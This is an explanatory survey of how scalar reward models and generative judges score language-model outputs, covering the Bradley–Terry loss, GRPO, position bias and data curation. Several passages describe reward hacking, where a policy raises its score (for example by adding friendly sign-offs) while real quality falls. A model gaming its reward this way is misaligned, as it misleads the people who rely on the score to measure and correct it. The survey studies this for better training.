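# Scalar reward models and generative judges for scoring language model outputs: how they are trained and how they compare

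## What a scoring model is for, and how its designs differ

A scoring model is a language model that takes a prompt and one or more responses from another language model and returns a measure of the responses' quality. Developers use scoring models because training and testing a chatbot requires a very large number of assessments, and human readers are slow and expensive.

Scoring models come in two kinds. A scalar reward model returns a single number for a prompt and response. To build one, a developer takes an existing language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) with a layer that has one output. A generative judge keeps its original output layer and gives its verdict in tokens, either immediately or after a written analysis. Many papers call this kind a generative reward model, and "LLM-as-a-judge" usually means one that works from instructions,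 without special training.

One example will illustrate all the designs. A user writes: "My train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?" Answer A is "At 16:15." Answer B is "95 minutes is one hour and 35 minutes, so you will arrive at 16:05. Have a lovely trip!" A is correct but curt, while B is wrong but shows its working and is pleasant to read. Once someone marks A as the better answer, the prompt, the two answers and the label form a preference pair, the most common training material for scoring models. The labels record what annotators chose, so some of them reflect noise or personal taste. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

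### Reward, selection and evaluation

The best-known use of a scoring model is to provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a language model, called the policy, learns from scores on its own responses. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given text, in this case answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next they had annotators rank between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and trained a scalar reward model on the rankings. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so nine responses yield 36. Finally, the policy answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter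 InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Best-of-n selection leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses to one prompt, the scoring model ranks them, and the user gets only the top one. With n = 2, the traveller above receives whichever of A and B the scorer ranks higher. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to solutions that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had written for grade-school mathematics problems, and reported that the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

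The remaining use is evaluation, which means comparing finished systems or successive versions of one system. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Its choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. Scalar models can also be used for evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model's scores to decide which version of the SFT model to keep.

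A flaw in the scorer does more harm in some of these uses than in others. In an evaluation, a judge that favours friendly sign-offs will misrank a few systems. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in whatever direction raises the score, so before long every answer ends with a friendly sign-off. The score keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

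### How reinforcement learning uses a score

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) recur throughout the literature. In both, the policy samples responses and the scoring model scores them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response, meaning how much better or worse it did than expected. It makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

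PPO and GRPO differ in where the expectation comes from. PPO trains another large model, the value function, to predict the reward. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it as the fourth model, alongside the policy, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy. GRPO instead has the policy answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average score as the expectation. If four answers to the train question score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm reinforces the first and last and discourages the middle two. If all four score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. A scorer that cannot distinguish between similar answers is therefore of little use for GRPO, even if it gets the easy cases right.

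Both algorithms also limit how far the policy can move. Within an update, they use clipping, which removes any further gain in the training objective once a token's probability has shifted in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time. Over the whole run, they use a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. For a single response, it can be estimated as the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward to reduce over-optimisation.

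### From reward models to trained judges

The scalar design is older. In 2022, InstructGPT followed a method that other researchers had already tried on summarisation, and made it the standard way to train chatbots. Prompted judges became common in 2023 with the work of Zheng and colleagues, who relied mainly on written instructions to existing models such as GPT-4. In 2024, several groups began to train generative judges. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction, while others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one. Training judges with reinforcement learning followed in 2025. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, as did Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta in *J1*. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's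 book still presents a scalar model as the default architecture.

### Four separate design choices

The terms "scalar" and "generative" each cover several design choices: the form of the output, whether the model reasons before scoring, how many responses it reads at once, and how its developers trained it. Most of these choices can vary independently. Liu and colleagues, for example, crossed three kinds of output with two patterns of scoring and could name a method for each of the six combinations.

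**Output form.** A scalar reward model might return 1.3 for the train question with answer A and 0.4 with answer B. (All scores for the train question are invented.) The numbers have no unit, and only the gap between them matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the usual training loss assumes, the probability of preferring A is the logistic function of that gap, so a gap of 0.9 corresponds to about 71%.

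A generative judge answers in words, but a developer can still get a graded score from it. Zhang and colleagues appended a question asking whether the answer is correct, and used the probability that the model assigned to the token "Yes" as the score. *RRC* (2026) describes the same method for judges that rate responses with a digit. The two families can be very similar here, since the conventional scorer that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison also took its score from a single special token, with a slightly different formula for turning it into a value between 0 and 1. Unlike that scorer, the generative judge can write something before it answers.

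A label-only judge outputs its verdict token at once, while a reasoning judge writes an analysis first. It might write that 14:40 plus an hour is 15:40, that another 35 minutes makes 16:15, and that answer B is therefore wrong. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the two kinds of scorer they compare disagree sharply about a wrong solution. The solution, to a problem about the cost of streaming services, did not account for the word "each". A conventional scorer gave it a 0.999 probability of being correct, while the reasoning judge, averaged over many sampled analyses, gave it 0.0015. The example is hand-picked, and the two scorers differ in output form as well as in reasoning, so it cannot show which difference caused the gap. The label-only judge in the same paper is a more useful comparison.

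A judge's accuracy also depends on what it writes before its verdict. With the standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues, which asked for a short explanation first, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 3 when it supplied a reference solution. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are thin evidence, but the differences are large.

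A model can also reason in text and still produce its score from a scalar layer. Liu and colleagues describe one such system, CLoud, which writes a critique before scoring, and they call this hybrid semi-scalar. They also note that because a generative judge samples its text, it can assess the same response several times and reach different verdicts, which can then be combined by vote, whereas a scalar model returns the same number every time.

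There is evidence that whether a generative judge reasons affects the policies trained against it, not only its test scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained judges on labels from a larger model, the gold judge, and treated those labels as the truth. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges easily learned to hack the reward, while policies trained against reasoning judges could do well when scored by the gold judge. A comparison that groups both kinds of judge together as "generative" would hide this difference.

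**One response or two.** A pointwise model scores one response by itself. A pairwise model receives two responses in the same input and returns a preference between them. Zheng and colleagues warn that grading answers separately may miss subtle differences, but they also found that pairwise judges are sensitive to order. When judges compared pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in under 24%, mostly because it chose whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, and both models are now old. The number of comparisons is a more lasting problem. *RewardAnything* (2025) notes that ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, against ten separate scores. Preferences must also be converted into scores for use in reinforcement learning, which *IRPM* (2026) counts as a drawback of pairwise judges.

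The literature uses both "pairwise" and "pointwise" ambiguously. "Pairwise" may describe the training data or the input. A Bradley–Terry reward model is trained on pairs but scores each response alone, so it is pointwise. Whitehouse and colleagues apply the same idea to a reasoning judge, which rates the two responses in separate runs on a scale from 0 to 10 and is rewarded in training only if the preferred response gets the higher rating. Liu and colleagues use "pointwise" for any model that gives each response its own score, including their own judge, which may read several responses together before scoring them. If such a judge reads responses A and B together and returns 9 and 2, this report classifies the input as pairwise and the output as scores, because the judge could compare the responses.

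**Training objective.** A prompted judge has no training objective of its own. Other scoring models are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, SFT on labels or on written judgments, DPO, or reinforcement learning. Papers often change the objective and the data together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whitehouse and colleagues avoided this by reusing the 22,000 synthetic preference pairs used to train an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, and replacing its DPO training with GRPO.

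The phrase "PPO-style training" can refer to training either the policy or the judge. PPO or GRPO can train a policy on a judge's scores. The same algorithms can also train a judge, which samples written judgments and receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. From here on, the phrase means training the judge unless the text names the policy.

The table places four systems on these axes, with an invented but typical output for the train question.

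| System | Output | Reasons first | Responses per input | Training | Output for the train question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model of Ouyang and colleagues | Number | No | One | Bradley–Terry loss on human rankings | 1.3 for A; 0.4 for B |
| Label-only judge of Zhang and colleagues | Token, read as a probability | No | One | SFT on "Yes" and "No" labels | "Yes" at 0.8 for A; at 0.6 for B |
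| Prompted judge of Zheng and colleagues | Tokens | Yes, briefly | Two | None for this task | A short explanation, then "A" |
| Pointwise judge of Whitehouse and colleagues | Tokens that state a score | Yes | One | GRPO on preference pairs | An analysis, then 9 for A; another, then 2 for B |

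## Scalar reward models and the Bradley–Terry loss

A scalar reward model has a linear layer with a single output on top of the language model's body. The body turns each input token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates these lists layer by layer. The linear layer then multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

The linear layer usually takes the hidden state of the last token, which marks the end of the response. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt and response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists hidden states of 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B, so the new layer adds only a few thousand weights to a model that has billions. Training normally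 adjusts the rest of the model too, so the hidden state changes to carry whatever information predicts the annotators' choices.

### Deriving the loss

Preference pairs contain no scores, so developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published one in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. They gave each item i a positive strength u_i and set the probability that i beats j to u_i / (u_i + u_j).

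A linear layer can return negative numbers, so the reward model's score r represents the logarithm of the strength, which means that u = e^r. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) gives:

P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the label has probability σ(r_w − r_l). Taking logarithms turns the product over all pairs into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The loss for one pair is therefore:

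−log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the correct answer to the train question scores 2.0 and the wrong one 1.0. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(1.0) = 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. The gradient has a weight of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down in proportion to this weight. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 1.31 and the weight 0.73. If the correct answer led by 3 points, the weight would be only 0.05. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely separates. But the weight never reaches zero, so the model can always reduce its loss by widening a gap that is already correct. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained such models for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, more than one pass over the data led to overfitting.

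Adding 5 to both scores gives 7.0 and 6.0 and leaves the probability, loss and gradient unchanged. Doubling the original scores does change them, since a gap of 2 means a probability of 0.88. The added constant could even differ for every prompt without affecting any comparison between responses to the same prompt. The model therefore learns score differences within a prompt, and the loss does not fix the level of scores from one prompt to the next. If an answer about a train time scores 2.0 and a poem scores 1.0, the first is not necessarily the better response.

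Wang and colleagues' best model gave scores between −33.5 and 2.7 on RewardBench, a test set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one. Developers can use such a model to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but they cannot filter a whole dataset with a single cut-off score. GRPO avoids this problem because it subtracts the group's average score, which cancels the unknown constant.

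### Ties, disagreement and cycles

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) explains the formula by assuming that every response has one true value, which each annotator perceives with a personal error, and that annotators pick the response that looks better to them. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, whose curve has a similar shape. The assumption that all annotators are estimating the same value and differ only by noise is much stronger than the assumption about the exact curve.

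The formula does not allow for ties, because the probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to 1. To avoid ties, Wang and colleagues let annotators call either response slightly better, better or much better, or reject both as invalid, but not call them equal. Several annotators labelled each pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar labels. They discarded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero and the 10% where even these three labels were far apart. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

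Part of that rise comes from discarding the hard cases, which leaves the model with no training pairs of equal quality. A developer could keep ties by counting each one as half a win for each answer, so that the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. Without training on ties, small models in particular can do badly on them. RewardBench 2 has a category that tests whether a model gives similar scores to equally good answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores in this category of 34.0 for a Bradley–Terry model with 0.6 billion parameters and 81.2 for one with 8 billion.

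Disagreement among annotators is easier to accommodate, up to a point. If 70% of annotators prefer a brief answer to a chatty one, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_w − r_l) = 0.7, which means a reward gap of 0.85. The gap reflects the size of the majority, but a single number cannot show whether annotators have firm, opposite preferences or are all undecided and each pick the brief answer 70% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by having the model output a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, so an answer that divides opinion can have peaks at both ends of the scale.

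No set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each result requires a score gap of 0.85, so r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A would have to sum to 2.54, but they always sum to zero. The best fit scores all three equally and predicts 50% for every comparison, even though annotators have a clear preference in each one. Replacing the logistic curve with another would not help, because scoring each response with a single number always puts the responses in one order.

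A group of annotators can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 67% of the votes. If each answer won with 70%, some annotators would have to be contradicting themselves, because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three results. Sun and colleagues credit the objection to Munos and colleagues (2023), but their own experiments could not contain a cycle, because scalar reward models supplied the labels. Common ways of collecting data also hide cycles. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators for rankings, which rule out cycles within one person's labels, and HelpSteer2-Preference has only two responses per prompt, too few to form a cycle. These datasets therefore provide little evidence about how often human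 preferences are cyclic.

### Why one comparison per response can be enough

The Bradley–Terry model normally needs many comparisons per item. In the Chatbot Arena data that Sun and colleagues cite, users had compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling data, by contrast, N responses typically come with N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

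Reward models get around this by learning one function from the features of a response to its score, rather than estimating each score separately. Every comparison helps to fit that function. Sports analysts similarly predict a new team's strength from its players and budget. In the simplest case, the body of the language model is frozen and only the linear layer is trained. Liu, Shi and Sun show that the Bradley–Terry loss then reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. If responses with correct arithmetic win often enough across thousands of unrelated questions, the features that indicate correct arithmetic acquire a positive weight, and the model can score an answer that no annotator has seen.

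Sun and colleagues prove that this works in the limit for a small neural network on top of fixed features. If the true reward varies smoothly with the features and few comparisons are extremely lopsided, the error in the predicted preference probabilities shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows. Up to a logarithmic factor, their bound on this error is proportional to n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)), where β measures smoothness, α measures how rare lopsided comparisons are, and d is the number of features.

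The theorem offers little reassurance in practice because its bound shrinks very slowly as data grows. With β = 2, α = 1 and 4,096 features, the exponent is about −0.001, so a million times more data would tighten the bound by little more than 1%. Reward models evidently learn much faster. A plausible reason is that pretraining has already arranged the features so that only a few directions matter for quality, which the bound does not reflect.

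The same analysis can help decide which pairs to label. When one response is almost certain to win, a small error in the predicted probability becomes a large error in the score gap, about 25 times as large at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.5. This is a reason to compare responses of similar quality, but very similar responses produce noisy labels. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten for each prompt, the resulting reward models often failed to improve best-of-n selection at all.

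Training on comparisons between responses to different prompts gave better results. The loss permits such comparisons, and they also put the scores for different prompts on a common scale. The gains were largest where responses to the same prompt were similar. In these experiments, a reward model supplied the preference labels by comparing scores, which it can do for any two responses. People may find it much harder to compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a train time and a poem.

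### Whether the model is needed at all

Only the order of the scores matters for best-of-n selection. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to rank responses correctly but does not need accurate preference probabilities. They propose labeling every preferred response 1 and every rejected response 0, then training an ordinary classifier on single responses instead of pairs. The score is the classifier's raw output, before it is converted into a probability.

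They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six base models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Existing reward models served as the gold judge and labelled the pairs, with errors added at rates between 5% and 38%. Each trained model then chose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

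The Bradley–Terry loss lost its advantage once labels became noisy, even though the added errors followed a logistic curve, as the model assumes. Human labels are probably that noisy. The annotators in Ouyang and colleagues' study agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time if they err independently and equally often. The result may not carry over to reward models that are trained in full, because those tested here were small networks or decision trees on frozen features.

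Ranking responses correctly is also not quite enough for reinforcement learning, which averages scores over many samples. Suppose three responses score 1, 2 and 4. A policy that always gives the second response averages 2, while one that alternates between the first and third averages 2.5. Changing the 4 to 2.5 preserves the order but lowers the alternating policy's average to 1.75, below the other's 2.

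### Ratings and margins

Regression is the main alternative to learning from comparisons. Annotators rate each response by itself, for instance from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and training minimises the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. A score of 4 then means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt, and the scores no longer include an arbitrary constant. But ratings are coarse. Wang and colleagues found that annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

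Earlier comparisons of regression with Bradley–Terry training had used different data for each. Wang and colleagues had both ratings and preferences for the same prompts and responses, and trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They also tested two ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), subtracts m from the gap. Their own scaled loss, −m log σ(r_w − r_l), has the same effect as repeating the pair m times. For a pair with m = 3, the losses are:

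| Score gap, r_w − r_l | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss stays high even when the model ranks a pair correctly, while the scaled loss gives the most weight to serious mistakes. On RewardBench, models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5, compared with 92.7 for the scaled loss and 93.0 for regression on helpfulness. Training with regression first and then the scaled loss gave 93.7.

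The difference between 92.7 and 93.0 is too small to interpret, especially as the researchers used RewardBench itself to choose among saved versions of each model. Removing 42 training prompts that shared some wording with the test set was enough to lower the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3. When the second stage used preferences derived from the old ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than regression alone. The improvement therefore seems to come from new information in the preference labels, which only the scaled loss could use. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from combining the two objectives, including better resistance to reward hacking on unfamiliar inputs.

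Margins normally require annotators to grade the strength of each preference. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin et al., 2025) instead computes them from the reward model itself, which keeps its original output layer alongside the new one. The margin is the SFT loss on the rejected response minus that on the preferred one. When the preferred response is much more predictable to the model, the loss requires a wider gap between the two scores. The margin becomes negative if the rejected response is more predictable, which relaxes this requirement and limits the damage from a doubtful label. The paper reports a 13% improvement over the plain loss in ranking role-play dialogues. However, the method also expands its own training set, so the margin may not account for all of the improvement, and role-play is a narrow test.

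*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a regularisation term to the Bradley–Terry loss and reports over 5% better accuracy on complex tasks in the RM-Bench test set. Such gains do not always hold in broader tests. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared reward models derived from Google's Gemma-2-27B, every variant with a modified loss had a lower average score than the original Skywork model. They limit this conclusion to that family of models.

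### Data quality and scale in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, kept the plain Bradley–Terry loss and focused on the training data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and selected 26 million to train eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The selection began with eight rounds in which people and language models worked together. Annotators checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and running code where necessary. The researchers trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs that it got wrong or predicted with low confidence, and retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models then labelled these, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. After about a million pairs, the process continued without people. The researchers kept a pair if the best reward model agreed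 with its existing label, and language models decided the rest. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, filtered the pairs further.

In tests on an early mixture of 16 million preference pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial model, whereas adding checked pairs kept raising the score. About 290,000 pairs, or 1.8% of that mixture, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

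Human annotation alone was not enough either. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. Filtering by language models without human examples added 0.1. Models trained on three comparable subsets of the data differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gains of 0.1 and 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is unlikely to be.

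The researchers also reversed the labels of the discarded pairs and added them to the training set of an experimental model, and its average over seven test sets rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This improvement implies that a large share of the public labels were backwards.

A reward model can also score high because its training labels and the benchmark's labels came from the same source. Wang and colleagues found that an earlier Skywork model beat theirs by 11 to 19 points on parts of RewardBench where GPT-4 had decided the correct answers, but by at most about 2 points where humans had. They suspected that this was because the Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgments. Language models also labelled much of the new training set, so the same suspicion applies there. But shared labels cannot explain the whole improvement. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 on a test set of real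 human preferences, against 64.2 for the best earlier open model, and 83.4 against 64.4 on a test set with objectively correct answers.

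## Judges trained to predict a label

The preference pairs that train a scalar reward model can also train a generative judge. Given a prompt to choose the better response, the judge learns to output the verdict token that matches the label. In this method, called label distillation, the labels come from a person or a stronger language model, and the judge does not see the reasons behind them.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained label-only judges on grades from a larger model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b graded responses from 0 to 9, reasoning at length before each grade. The researchers kept about 164,000 graded examples and used them to train models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to output only the grade.

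The loss for one example is:

−log π(label | prompt, responses)

Here π is the probability that the judge assigns to the correct verdict token. If the label is A and the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. At 0.9 it falls to 0.11. This is the ordinary SFT loss (also called cross-entropy), applied to a single token.

### How close this is to Bradley–Terry

At the verdict position, the output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a number z, called a logit. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If only "A" and "B" have any appreciable probability, then:

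P(A) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)) = σ(z_A − z_B)

When the label is A, the loss is therefore −log σ(z_A − z_B), which is the Bradley–Terry loss with a difference of logits in place of a difference of scores. Because the output layer is linear, z_A − z_B is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, like the score of a scalar reward model. The judge's weights in this sum come from pretraining, while a scalar model's new layer learns its weights from the preference data.

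A scalar reward model processes each response in a separate run, so each hidden state depends on only one of the responses, and the model's preference has to be a difference between two independent scores. A pairwise judge has both responses in its input, so z_A − z_B can depend on any relation between them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2024) writes the general case as a function s(y₁, y₂), the log-odds that response y₁ beats response y₂. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which s(y₁, y₂) = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

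This freedom comes from the pairwise input and has little to do with generating text. A label-only judge that answers "Yes" or "No" about one response at a time scores each response independently of the others, so its scalar score, z_Yes − z_No, always puts responses in a single order.

### Cycles

A pairwise judge can reproduce cycles of preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but a scalar reward model cannot. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, explains that such cycles can be systematic because the items have several aspects, and different aspects decide different comparisons. For example, correctness might decide one comparison between answers, tone another and brevity a third.

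To test this, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with deliberate cycles. Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the preferences correctly, while the researchers' own model predicted all of them. They compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, which is somewhat unfair, since even the best possible ranking would have scored only about 67%. Because the cycles were artificial, the experiment does not measure how common they are in human preferences.

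Their model reads each response separately and gets this flexibility by assigning each one a vector instead of a single number. For two-dimensional vectors (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), the log-odds that the first response is preferred are a₁b₂ − b₁a₂. If the second coordinate is always 1, this reduces to a₁ − a₂, the Bradley–Terry case. Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, produce a cycle in which each response has log-odds of 0.87 over the next, or a probability of 70%. Swapping two responses reverses the sign of the log-odds, so their order cannot affect the verdict. This is not guaranteed for a judge that reads both responses in one input.

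### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Let s(A, B) be the log-odds that the judge prefers the first response when A comes first, and s(B, A) the same log-odds when B comes first. An unbiased judge would satisfy s(A, B) = −s(B, A), but the loss does not require this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to the architecture, in which tokens can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses during training, which helps, but the researchers say the output remains "highly asymmetric".

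Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, splits a pairwise score into two parts:

content = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

Suppose a judge of the train question returns s(A, B) = 2.0 and s(B, A) = 1.0. It picks whichever answer comes first, with a probability of 88% when A is first and 73% when B is first. The content part is 0.5, a mild preference for the correct answer A, and the order part is 1.5. Someone who tested the judge only with A first would conclude that it was right and quite confident.

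Kirin had made this mistake in an earlier version of the paper. The evaluator was a small network that compared two replies using a frozen language model's hidden states, and it was trained with the replies in shuffled order. It picked the preferred reply in 94.9% of test pairs when that reply always came first, but in only 19.2% when it always came second. The content part of its score, used alone, picked the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs. With more passes over the training data, the order effect vanished, while the accuracy of the content part hardly changed. This is one author's preprint about a network much smaller than a generative judge, but the arithmetic applies to any pairwise scorer.

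Large judges show the same bias. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test of judges on formal mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. OpenAI's GPT-4o was biased towards the second position instead. Written reasoning does not remove the bias. RRM-7B, a judge that reasons before its verdict, scored 75.8 on an instruction-following test with the responses in one order and 29.6 in another, according to *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

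More training data may reduce the bias. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) reports that its judges became steadily more consistent across orders during training, with the largest gains in the weaker of two starting models. Developers can also train on both orders of every pair, or balance the labels so that neither position wins more often. Once the judge is in use, they can correct for the bias directly by running it in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the computation. In the example above, the judge gives A a probability of 0.88 when A comes first and 0.27 when it comes second. The average is about 0.57, so A still wins narrowly.

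### Hard labels, soft labels and digits

A hard label is a single verdict. A soft label gives each verdict a probability, which can come from a vote among annotators or from the stronger model's verdict-token probabilities. If the soft label is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, the loss is −0.7 log P(A) − 0.3 log P(B), which is lowest when P(A) is 0.7. A hard label of A on the same pair always pushes P(A) towards 1. Over many similar pairs, the hard labels would average out to 70% for A, but a large model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can memorise the individual labels instead. The label-only judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* did best with only one or two passes over the training data.

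Labels can also be digits, but cross-entropy treats them as unrelated categories. If the correct grade is 7 and the judge gives "7" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the remaining probability goes to 8 or to 1. Regression would penalise the 1 far more than the 8.

The numerical order of the digits matters again when a developer reads the judge's output as an expected score, s = Σ x·p(x), where p(x) is the probability of digit x after rescaling so that the probabilities of the allowed digits sum to 1. Suppose a judge puts 0.5 on 7, 0.3 on 8 and 0.2 on 4 for one response, and 0.5 on 7, 0.4 on 8 and 0.1 on 4 for another. The most likely digit is 7 for both, but the expected scores are 3.5 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 6.7 and 3.5 + 3.2 + 0.4 = 7.1. GRPO relies on such differences, so *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used expected scores as the reward.

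*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the mean of the verdict token's distribution with the most likely verdict, using judges that had no special training. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. It also worked better without written reasoning than with it in 30 of 40 cases, which suggests that the distribution is especially useful in judges that answer without reasoning first.

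The same approach works for "Yes" and "No". Several tokens may express the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes", so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of each verdict's tokens and divides the "Yes" total by the sum of both totals. Sampling one verdict instead gives only a yes or no, which leaves many responses tied. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained judges without written rationales and used their confidence, rather than a bare verdict, as the reward for a policy.

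Expected scores can be wrong if a score takes up more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a judge that graded responses from 0 to 100 but produced its scores one digit at a time. Calculating the expected value from the first token would have turned 85 into 8, and the study's quality threshold would then have rejected every response without raising an error. The researchers caught this in a check before scoring and switched to reading the written score, which tended to be a round number. A scale from 0 to 9 avoids the problem because each score is a single digit.

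### Training procedures in Generative Verifiers

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues trained their label-only judge on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to reasoning problems. Each input contained the problem, one solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The target was the single token "Yes" or "No".

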